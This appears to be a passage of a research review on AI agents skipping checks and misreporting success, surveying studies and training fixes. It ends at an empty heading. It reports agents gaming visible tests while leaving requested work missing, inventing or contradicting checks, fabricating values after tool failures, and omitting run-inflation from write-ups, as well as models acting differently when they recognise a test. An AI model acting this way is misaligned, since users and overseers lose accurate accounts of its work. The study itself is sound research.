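The tests gave accurate results about the demo page, but the user had asked for a library. In half of the runs with access to the tests, the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude built a fully working library in all three of its runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a looser prompt that also differed in other ways. With either prompt, GPT-5.5 left much of the library unused or missing whenever it ran the tests.

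The experiment used one task and three runs for each combination of model and prompt, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is. Ma and colleagues present it as a case study and leave the question of frequency open.

The six agents without access to the hidden tests built real libraries and wrote unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. These tests couldn't show whether the table worked when someone clicked on it or dragged a column. The agents had internet access and permission to install software, so they could have tried the table in a browser. Five never considered this. The sixth, a Claude run, considered "a more comprehensive end-to-end test" in an automated browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". It had the highest score of the six, 189, but still failed 33 of the browser tests.

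## Claiming a result that was never checked

If an agent skips a test but reports that everything works, the user has no reason to check the untested part. The agent could instead say what it left untested, so that the user knows where to look.

### Three kinds of unfounded report

Suppose a model delivers the chess position with the impossible check and assures the user that it is legal. Any of these could have happened:

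- **Unchecked claim:** the model never tested the position and stated a guess as fact.
- **Invented check:** the model said it had run `status()`, but it never did.
- **Contradicted result:** the model ran `status()`, which returned `OPPOSITE_CHECK`, and reported that the position had passed.

A user who reads only the report can't tell a misreported check from an invented one, but a record of the session usually shows the difference. If the model ran the check and misreported it, the record contains a result that conflicts with the report. If the model invented the check, the record doesn't contain it. A vague statement such as "I double-checked" is harder to refute, because the model may have checked by reasoning alone.

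The record of what a model did doesn't always show what it believed. An unchecked claim is careless, but it isn't dishonest unless the model doubted the claim or knew it was implying a check that hadn't happened. Claude's mistaken statement that a screen had no language picker was probably careless. An invented check is more suspicious, because the model's context shows that it never ran the check. But models also misdescribe their own processing when they have nothing to gain, as Claude did when it explained how it added two numbers. If a model reports a result that contradicts the check's output, it could have misread the output. "Dishonest" fits best when a model's reasoning shows that it registered a fact and the model then denies or hides that fact in its report.

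In 2025, people often complained that OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have done checks it had not done. Researchers who tested a pre-release version reported that it often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what models report when a tool fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about records in fictional systems, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model had to call a tool, which always failed in one of eight ways. Retrying brought the same result, so the only accurate answer was that the lookup had failed.

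Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged responses dishonest if they gave a value without a warning or refused for a false reason. For example, a model might refuse by claiming that it can't access account balances, even though the tool's description lists this ability.

The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that fell within the tools' described abilities. One prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With this prompt, 97 responses (14.10%) were dishonest, and 96 of those gave a value. The table compares this prompt with one that didn't mention tool output. Each percentage in the table is based on 86 questions.

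| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest: told to use the tool's value | Dishonest: no such instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as `[REDACTED]` | ok | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Garbled text | ok | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% | 5.8% |
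| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |

With the first prompt, the model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, 18.8% of responses were dishonest.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that dishonesty depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals the failure, but the content of the result seems to matter too. Among failures with an "ok" status, the rate of dishonesty was highest when text appeared in place of the value, and lower when the value was visibly missing. The benchmark never paired the same content with both statuses, so it can't show how much the status matters by itself.

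"Dishonest" is also a broad label, covering both "The current balance is $4,182.30" and "The current balance is #Zx!!", although a user would probably believe the first and question the second. The two failures with the highest rates both gave the model text to repeat, so many of these responses may have been less misleading than an invented number.

The model could probably recognise most of the failures. When the prompt also required it to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering, dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the result that didn't name a failure state reduced them only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues argue that the status line works because it gives the model something to do other than answer. But the prompt that required the status line also listed the kinds of failure to look for. And because every tool result in the benchmark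 was unusable, a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly.

Agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents, don't seem to provide this alternative. The researchers examined the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed. They also tested three smaller or open models, and all three fabricated more often, by 6 to 17 percentage points, when told to rely on the tool's value. None of the four models tested was among the strongest of 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

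### When a tool's output is misleading

An agent can also make a false claim because a tool gave it misleading output. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. A search for the year 1920 matched 4,772 documents, but the tool fetched only 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that told the user the archive held 20 matching documents would be wrong, though nothing it had seen would contradict the claim.

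To measure the effect of the wording, Jeffries kept each tool result the same and described it in two ways. The misleading version left out a limit on the search, the total number of matches, that a page number was an estimate, or the kind of identifier shown. The clear version included the missing information. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 32 questions five times with each version. The table gives the share of answers that contained a false or unsupported claim. Each figure is based on 120 answers.

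| Missing information | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how much text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| Total number of matches | 62% | 0% |
| Page number is an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Kind of identifier | 100% | 94% |

Clear wording made a large difference in three of the four cases, but some of the clear versions also included instructions for the agent. One had an instruction not to tell the user that a search term was absent, while the misleading version of the same result had text allowing the agent to say so. The improvement therefore comes from both better information and better instructions.

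The identifier questions asked for the number of a page scan, but the tool's output included only a document number. In the clear version, the label `doc:` marked it as one. Only 7 of 120 answers said that the output didn't contain a scan number. The agents seem to have used whatever appeared where an answer might be, as with the placeholders in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. This mistake is hard to notice in the archive because nearly every document number is also the number of an unrelated scan.

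The misleading wording also misled verifiers. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about search limits, totals and estimates, and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. The models accepted the answers in all 90 checks, then rejected them every time when only the tool's text was changed to the clear wording.

A further test used 46 false answers that agents had written themselves. When verifiers saw only the misleading tool output, they accepted 96% of the answers as supported and 98% as correct. When they also saw the missing facts, they still accepted 61% as supported but none as correct. A verifier therefore needs evidence from outside the tool's output, and it needs to be asked whether the answer is correct rather than whether it is supported.

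Jeffries chose cases with known faults, so these rates don't show how often tools mislead agents in practice. In three of the four cases, the agents had no way to know what the tool had left out, so their false claims are poor evidence of dishonesty.

### Reports that mislead by omission

A report can mislead without containing a false statement. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, an agent could truthfully report that its table passed the browser tests but leave out that the library was missing.

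Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found serious omissions in two research write-ups. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips to invent a better way to train language models. They then compared the results with a recent human-developed method that the models hadn't seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement after an adjustment for training time, and Fable's method brought no improvement.

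Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Results vary by chance from run to run, so the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the method's true average.

The transcripts showed that both models understood this would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the repetition only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention it. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that those methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on.

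Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Still, it is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a false answer after a tool failure, because the models' reasoning contained what the write-ups omitted or played down. The comparison involves only one research task, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, left out something similar. The human method was probably in its training data, and Astra based its own method on a partial version of it. Astra searched the starting code for the human method's name but never mentioned that method in its write-up.

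### Anthropic's tests of false success reports

Anthropic tests whether its models honestly summarise a coding session in which tests fail and some features remain unbuilt. The results have improved greatly. Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from the company's June 2026 system card:

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

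The session already contains evidence of the failures, so this test mainly measures whether a model's report contradicts what it has seen. A model could do well on the test and still state untested guesses as fact. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did this in some real sessions, although it has the lowest rate in the table. Anthropic found that the later Opus 5 invented factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall.

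Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Anthropic, recent models can easily tell many of its evaluations from at least some kinds of real use. In coding tasks, its researchers suppressed Claude Mythos 5's internal representation of being graded, and the model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. This mostly changed how the model presented its work, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

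Recognising tests may affect newer models more. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how large these changes in behaviour are, or whether they make the model look better or worse. Anthropic says its earlier models have behaved in real use broadly as its tests predicted.

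### Misrepresented success in real coding sessions

Records of real work largely avoid this problem. In August 2026, researchers published an analysis of 8,600 coding sessions from their own use of coding agents and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions. They found that agents had severely misrepresented their success in about 1.8% of sessions.

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. For each one, it collected the agent's claims to the user about its work and compared them with the record. A claim counted against the agent if the record contradicted it, or if the agent said something worked without having tested it. Neither a general caution, such as "let me know if you hit issues", nor a later correction excused the claim.

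A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if the misrepresentation was blatant, such as an invented test result. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed disagreements between the two models while developing the method.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask a user about the design of some software, but the tool for asking questions was broken. The tool reported 16 times that the user had answered, but each answer was blank. The agent made up a decision for every question and saved them in a file as the user's choices. The user later asked "where the answers actually came from". The case closely resembles Sethi and colleagues' experiment, in which tools reported success and returned nothing usable.

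A milder case involved an agent that added a link to a web page. The agent couldn't see the page because it was behind a login, but still listed the link under "Verified working". The judge's instructions class this as misrepresentation, but not as severe.

The 1.8% figure leaves out such milder cases, so the full rate of misrepresented success is probably higher. The researchers also found it hard to catch agents that misled users by omission. And the figure combines unchecked claims, invented checks and contradicted results, so it doesn't show how common each is.

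Unchecked claims may be the most common of the three. Anthropic had Claude screen 886 everyday sessions in which a near-final version of Mythos 5 worked as a coding agent, then grouped the problems by hand. Guesses stated as fact were the most frequent problem, appearing 41 times.

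## Explanations for the failure to check

Unchecked guesses could come from how developers grade models, what training rewards, a lack of skill, or the time and computation that checking takes. Each explanation leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Graders give no credit for admitting doubt | Models guess when unsure, and abstain more if training penalises wrong answers |
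| Training rewards only the final result | Models check what the grader covers and neglect the rest |
| Models lack the skill of managing their own reasoning | Models can check, but do so at the wrong times |
| Checking often costs more than it is worth | Models skip checks mainly when checks are expensive or errors are rare or harmless |

Several experiments have tested the grading explanation causally by changing the reward, but they measured how often models abstain, not how often they check. Tsui's experiment with training on corrections is a partial causal test of the missing-skills explanation. The explanations based on final results and cost are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

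### Grading that rewards guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that models guess like this because most tests give zero points to both wrong answers and "I don't know".

Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

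If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the calculation changes:

expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining earns 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability *p* of being correct is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A grader can therefore set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*) to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. With a penalty of 1 point, its expected score would be 0.2 and it should answer.

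Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting doubt.

An incentive to guess doesn't necessarily discourage checking. Even when wrong answers aren't penalized, a check that leads to a repair raises the score from 0 to 1. But if the model finds an error it can't repair, the check doesn't improve the score, because withdrawing the answer scores no higher than leaving it in place.

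Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong, a check exposes half of the errors, and the model can repair half of those. Under ordinary grading, where a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, checking adds an average of 0.1 points per answer. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, each repair gains 4 points and withdrawing an answer the model can't repair saves 3, so the same check adds 0.7 points. Ordinary grading therefore weakens the incentive to check but doesn't remove it.

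*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how grading can discourage developers from adopting a check. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions. With the check, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the average score per question.

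| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1, no check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for every model, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who compares versions by accuracy would reject it. In the columns with a penalty, the prompt told the models how wrong answers would affect the score. The check also helped when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Because the researchers imposed the check, the experiment doesn't show when a model would run one itself.

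### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether the reward causes guessing. They trained copies of the small model Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out which. A right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer between copies and kept the other training settings nearly the same.

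Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, it got fewer than 2% wrong. At these penalties, it abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so its reluctance to answer depended on the puzzle's difficulty. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

The same method worked less well on competition maths problems with the larger Qwen3.5-4B. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and answered only about 63% correctly.

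*TruthRL* (2025) reports that training soon drives abstention to nearly zero if abstentions and wrong answers earn the same reward, but preserves it if wrong answers earn less. The training method samples several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. An abstention that scores the same as a wrong answer can score below a right answer but never above another response, so training gradually removes it.

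Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining then always scores better, and the model may learn to abstain on everything before it learns to find right answers. Once all its samples are abstentions, there is no difference between them to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this kind of collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

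In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the same reward for "I don't know" affected two small models very differently on medical multiple-choice questions. Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of questions and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, while Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question.

These experiments are strong evidence that rewards affect whether small models guess or abstain. They don't show that the models checked their answers more, because a model can learn to recognise a hard puzzle and abstain without testing any answer.

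### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Language models keep guessing even when told that wrong answers lose points, so assuming there is no penalty is probably not their only reason for guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the penalty was 100 points. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question, while one that never answers would score 0.

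In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models also kept answering as the penalty rose, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer didn't change this. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study abstained more when the stakes were higher, though not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

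Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that the wording of the prompt can affect how often models abstain far more than the stakes do. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise it.

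A model can fail to follow a confidence threshold because it doesn't know its chance of being right. To rule this out, Moon gave the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold. The models only had to compare two numbers, but they scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

These failures are consistent with the grading explanation, because a sentence in the prompt changes the stakes for one question but doesn't undo the training that shaped the model. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret their results this way. The results also fit the missing-skills explanation, since a model that never learned to weigh stakes would fail too.

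Training one model to respond to different stakes has proved difficult. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in the prompt, the model responded only weakly to it and did worse than separate models trained for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports another failed attempt and attributes the failure to noise from training across the full range of thresholds. Models seem to learn a fixed level of caution more easily than they learn to adjust it.

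### Rewarding only the final result

Much of the training for reasoning and coding models rewards a result that passes a grader, such as a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs a set of tests. This training could teach a model to pass the checks visible to it without rewarding it for creating others.

Suppose a user wants a program that reads files, and the grader never tests it on an empty file. A model that tests an empty file, finds a crash and fixes it earns the same reward as a model that doesn't. The extra test also uses tokens that the model may need to finish the task. Training on many such tasks therefore does not favour the extra test.

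This explanation fits several results. In *Building to the Test*, some agents that could run the browser tests passed nearly all of them but left parts of the requested library missing or unused. In Chen and colleagues' study of agent-written tests, telling models to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change how many tasks they solved, so a reward for solving those tasks would do little to encourage writing tests. In Bronder's experiment, an outcome reward would also have rewarded models for skipping the query when their answers were right by luck.

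But outcome rewards don't always discourage checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models reflect on their reasoning only occasionally before reinforcement learning, and much more often after training on task rewards. In maths, a check can change the final answer and therefore the reward. It is more convincing to claim only that training encourages checks that affect the reward.

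None of these studies varied what the grader covered and then counted the model's checks. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with graders that cover more or fewer of the requirements, and see whether each copy later checks the requirements its grader did not cover. The results above fit the explanation but could have other causes. For example, an agent might leave out the library because it misunderstood the request.

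### Missing metacognitive skills

People learn many habits for managing their own thinking, such as rechecking a doubtful step or changing approach when they are stuck, and with practice these habits become automatic and hard to notice. Some people who study AI alignment argue that language models have fewer and weaker such habits, and that this explains many of their careless errors. Written text usually contains people's conclusions but rarely their decisions about when to stop and think, so models have few examples to learn from. Reinforcement learning may then mostly select habits a model already has instead of building new ones.

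In November 2025, Kargupta and colleagues compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more time than the models thinking about how to approach the problem. The models could use many helpful behaviours but often didn't unless prompted, and they sometimes rechecked claims they had already verified. Prompting them to use the kind of reasoning that worked best for a task improved results in some cases and worsened them almost as often.

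Bronder's experiment also suggests that a model can have a skill but use it unreliably, since Qwen3-32B rarely failed on both attempts at the same puzzle. In Tsui's experiment, training a small model on examples of self-correction made it correct itself more often, but the experiment doesn't show that such training would make models run tools.

One reply to the missing-skills argument is that models do careless work partly because of how people rate it. Developers often train models on human preferences, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If raters prefer a polished guess to an honest "I couldn't confirm this", training can reward the guess even if the model monitors itself well. Better skills would then help much more with code, where tests can expose errors, than in conversation, where raters may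 not notice them.

A counterargument is that customers increasingly use models for work that requires correct results, which gives developers more incentive to train for accuracy. But training will probably still reward pleasing answers too, and better skills wouldn't remove the pressure to please.

The explanations based on skills and incentives overlap. Mohamadi and colleagues never taught their model how to monitor itself, yet it learned to abstain mainly on hard puzzles once wrong answers were penalized. Models may lack some checking skills because training has never rewarded them for learning them. But a reward can't guarantee that a model will learn these skills. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the related point that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its true chance of success.

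### When a check is worth its cost

Sometimes it is sensible not to check. Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being wrong, and an error causes a loss of *L*. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. A check catches and repairs an error with probability *q*, costs *C*, and causes an expected harm of *F* through false alarms, for example by leading the model to spoil a correct answer. The expected loss with a check is:

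*p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *C* + *F*

Checking therefore pays when:

*pqL* > *C* + *F*

For example, a model writes a script that has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a faulty script would make the user lose 60 minutes. If the script is wrong, a test run has a 50% chance of leading to a repair, so testing saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 minutes. The test takes 2 minutes. If it also leads to 10 minutes of needless changes for 5% of correct scripts, that adds an average of 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.35 minutes. The test is worth running because it takes 2.35 minutes on average and saves 9.

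Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it wrong, a web search would fix 90% of those errors, and a wrong answer would waste 10 minutes of the user's time. On average, a search would save 0.001 × 0.9 × 600 = 0.54 seconds. If the search takes 3 seconds, it takes more time than it saves, even without any false alarms.

Even a check that takes no extra time or compute can do harm, because it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If that is as bad as leaving a wrong answer in place, the condition becomes *pq* > (1 − *p*)*f*, where *f* is the chance that the check spoils a right answer. For Samanta and colleagues' models, this gives the break-even accuracy of about 73%.

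A check that is worthwhile for the user may have had no value during training, because the user bears the full loss from an error, while the training reward reflects only the points the grader deducts.

### How often rechecks change anything

Long and colleagues studied how reasoning models check their work within their written reasoning, without tools. Four models solved competition and other maths problems, and GPT-5 classified the steps. Reflection often accounted for a third or more of the steps. Some reflection steps reconsidered the whole approach, while others, which the researchers call rechecks, only checked an earlier result. About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed that result.

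The researchers then suppressed the rechecks in three models. When a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, software inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking and to continue. In a selective version, the software first looked up 30 similar rechecks from earlier solutions and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems.

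| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, all detected rechecks suppressed | Accuracy, selective suppression | Change in length, all | Change in length, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | −11.4% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | −11.0% | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | −12.7% | −8.9% |

Suppressing all detected rechecks lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, so some rechecks were useful. Selective suppression kept most of the savings with little or no loss of accuracy. Its small accuracy gains for two of the models could be due to chance, since two of the five problem sets have only 30 problems each.

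Fully suppressing rechecks in Qwen3-8B saved about 1,290 tokens per problem and caused one more failure in every 72 problems. The rechecks therefore used about 93,000 tokens for each additional correct answer, roughly the number in eight full solutions. That may be too many for a practice exercise but well worth using for an engineering calculation.

The 85–95% figure also overstates how often rechecking was unnecessary. A recheck counted as confirming if it found no error, so the figure includes rechecks that missed one. The proportion also depends on the problems. Long and colleagues built a collection of past rechecks for selective suppression, mostly from older competition problems, and about 30% of those rechecks had corrected something.

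The models reflected most often on the easier problems, even though the harder ones needed checking more. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, rechecks also made up a larger share of reflection on easier sets. This is poor evidence that models weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and it fits the missing-skills explanation better. The suppression experiment tests causally how much rechecks contribute to accuracy, but it doesn't show why models skip other checks.

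### Why cost doesn't excuse the chess position

Running `status()` on a chess position takes one tool call and can't raise a false alarm. Suppose the call takes one second, an impossible exercise would waste 10 minutes of the user's time, and the check would prevent 90% of such cases. Checking then saves time on average if the position has more than a 1 in 540 chance (about 0.19%) of being illegal. Even the most reliable of Feng and colleagues' chess-trained models produced illegal positions more often than that, at 0.28%.

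A model might skip the check because it assigns a very high probability to its position being legal. Skipping would then be reasonable given that confidence, and the problem would be the confidence itself rather than the effort of checking.

The effort of checking is also a poor explanation for the skipped queries in Bronder's puzzles and for Claude's mistaken claim about the language picker, since both checks would have been easy.

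## Ways to get outputs checked

Software, another agent, the harness or the model itself can check the model's output. Each method fixes only some of the four steps of a check.

### Reminders in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to check its work, which should affect the first step, deciding to check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beneath the Surface* by adding a general reminder to two harnesses that ran GPT-5.4. The reminder included advice such as verifying results. The table gives the average success rate over eight attempts at each task.

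| Tasks | Harness | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer service | MiniSWE | 27.4% | 27.8% |
| Bank customer service | Codex | 30.3% | 28.6% |
| Command-line work | MiniSWE | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Command-line work | Codex | 69.9% | 65.7% |

The first three differences are small enough to be chance, and the fourth is a loss. Luo and colleagues found that terminal agents almost always start a check, which may explain why a reminder adds so little. Prompts can also make results worse, as Madiraju's labelling prompt did with a small model.

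Specific changes to the harness beat the reminder in 15 of 16 comparisons. The comparisons favour these changes, because an automated search made them after analysing recorded runs and kept them for scoring well, partly on the same tasks used in the comparisons.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

Training on maths problems usually rewards a model for right answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded right verdicts instead. Each round of training had four stages:

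1. The model answered each question eight times.
2. A program compared the answers with the known solution and labelled them right or wrong.
3. The researchers dropped malformed answers and questions that the model had got wrong every time. From the rest, they picked equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
4. The model saw a question with one of its own answers and judged whether the answer was right. It earned a reward if its verdict matched the label.

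A weak model's answers are mostly wrong, so without the balance in the third stage, the model could earn high rewards by rejecting everything.

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models this way and trained copies of them to solve the same problems. They then tested all the models on six sets of maths problems and had them judge another model's solutions.

| Model size | Problems solved: trained to solve | Problems solved: trained to judge | Right verdicts: before training | Right verdicts: trained to solve | Right verdicts: trained to judge |
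|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. This fits the two smaller models, whose verdicts barely improved or got worse. But the largest model gained 4.4 percentage points from learning to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to judge.

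The models trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, although they were never rewarded for solving any. For the smallest model, however, learning to solve had raised the score only slightly. With majority voting over its answers to a standard set of 500 problems, it scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge.

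Models trained to judge also wrote solutions that were shorter by about a quarter to three-quarters. The researchers think these models check only when they suspect an error. They support this with a test in which GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into unfinished solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model recovered from these mistakes more often after learning to judge. But Wu and colleagues' models also learned to recognise inserted errors, and they still missed most of the errors they made themselves on Sudoku.

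Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the share of problems solved by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points compared with training only to solve problems. The method addresses the second step, detecting errors. It gives the model no practice in deciding when to check, because the model is always prompted for a verdict. The researchers tested the method only on small, older models and maths problems.

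### Learning from a stronger model's checks

A small model can also learn to check by imitating a larger one. Researchers usually record the larger model (the teacher) doing whole tasks, then train the smaller one (the student) to copy the recordings. These recordings include checks and repairs only of the teacher's work, but when the student works alone, it has to check its own outputs, which contain different mistakes.

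Luo and colleagues therefore had the teacher take over partway through the task:

1. The student works until it has a complete candidate.
2. The teacher continues with the same history and files. A temporary instruction tells it to test the candidate, repair any fault and test again.
3. The researchers keep the recording if the final work passes the official tests.
4. They delete the temporary instruction and train the student to imitate only the teacher's part.

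A correct candidate is useful too, because the teacher then shows how to confirm that the work is finished and stop.

The teacher was GLM-5.2, and each student trained on about 7,500 recordings. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the students on whole recordings of the teacher doing the same tasks.

| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Copied whole recordings | Copied checks on its own candidates |
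|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench2.1, the new method raised success by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points, which was 4.49 to 8.61 points more than copying whole recordings did. On SWE-bench Verified, which was unlike the training tasks, copying whole recordings lowered success by 6.40 to 25.87 points, while the new method's effect ranged from a 2.20-point drop to a 4.27-point gain.

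The researchers tested whether the source of the candidates explains the advantage by training the 9B model on four sets of recordings that differed only in which model produced the candidates. It solved 33.3% of tasks after training on its own candidates, 31.5% and 31.8% with candidates from the other two students, and 29.2% with the teacher's. These results support the explanation, but the scores varied so much between test runs that the differences among the three students' candidates could be due to chance.

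The method improves error detection and repair together. On average, 7.2 of the 12.7 points gained came from changes after the first candidate, but these figures don't show how much of that was due to better detection and how much to better repair. The other 5.5 points came from better first candidates, even though the students had imitated only what came after them. Imitating a stronger programmer may have made the students better at programming in general.

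### Checking equations while the model writes

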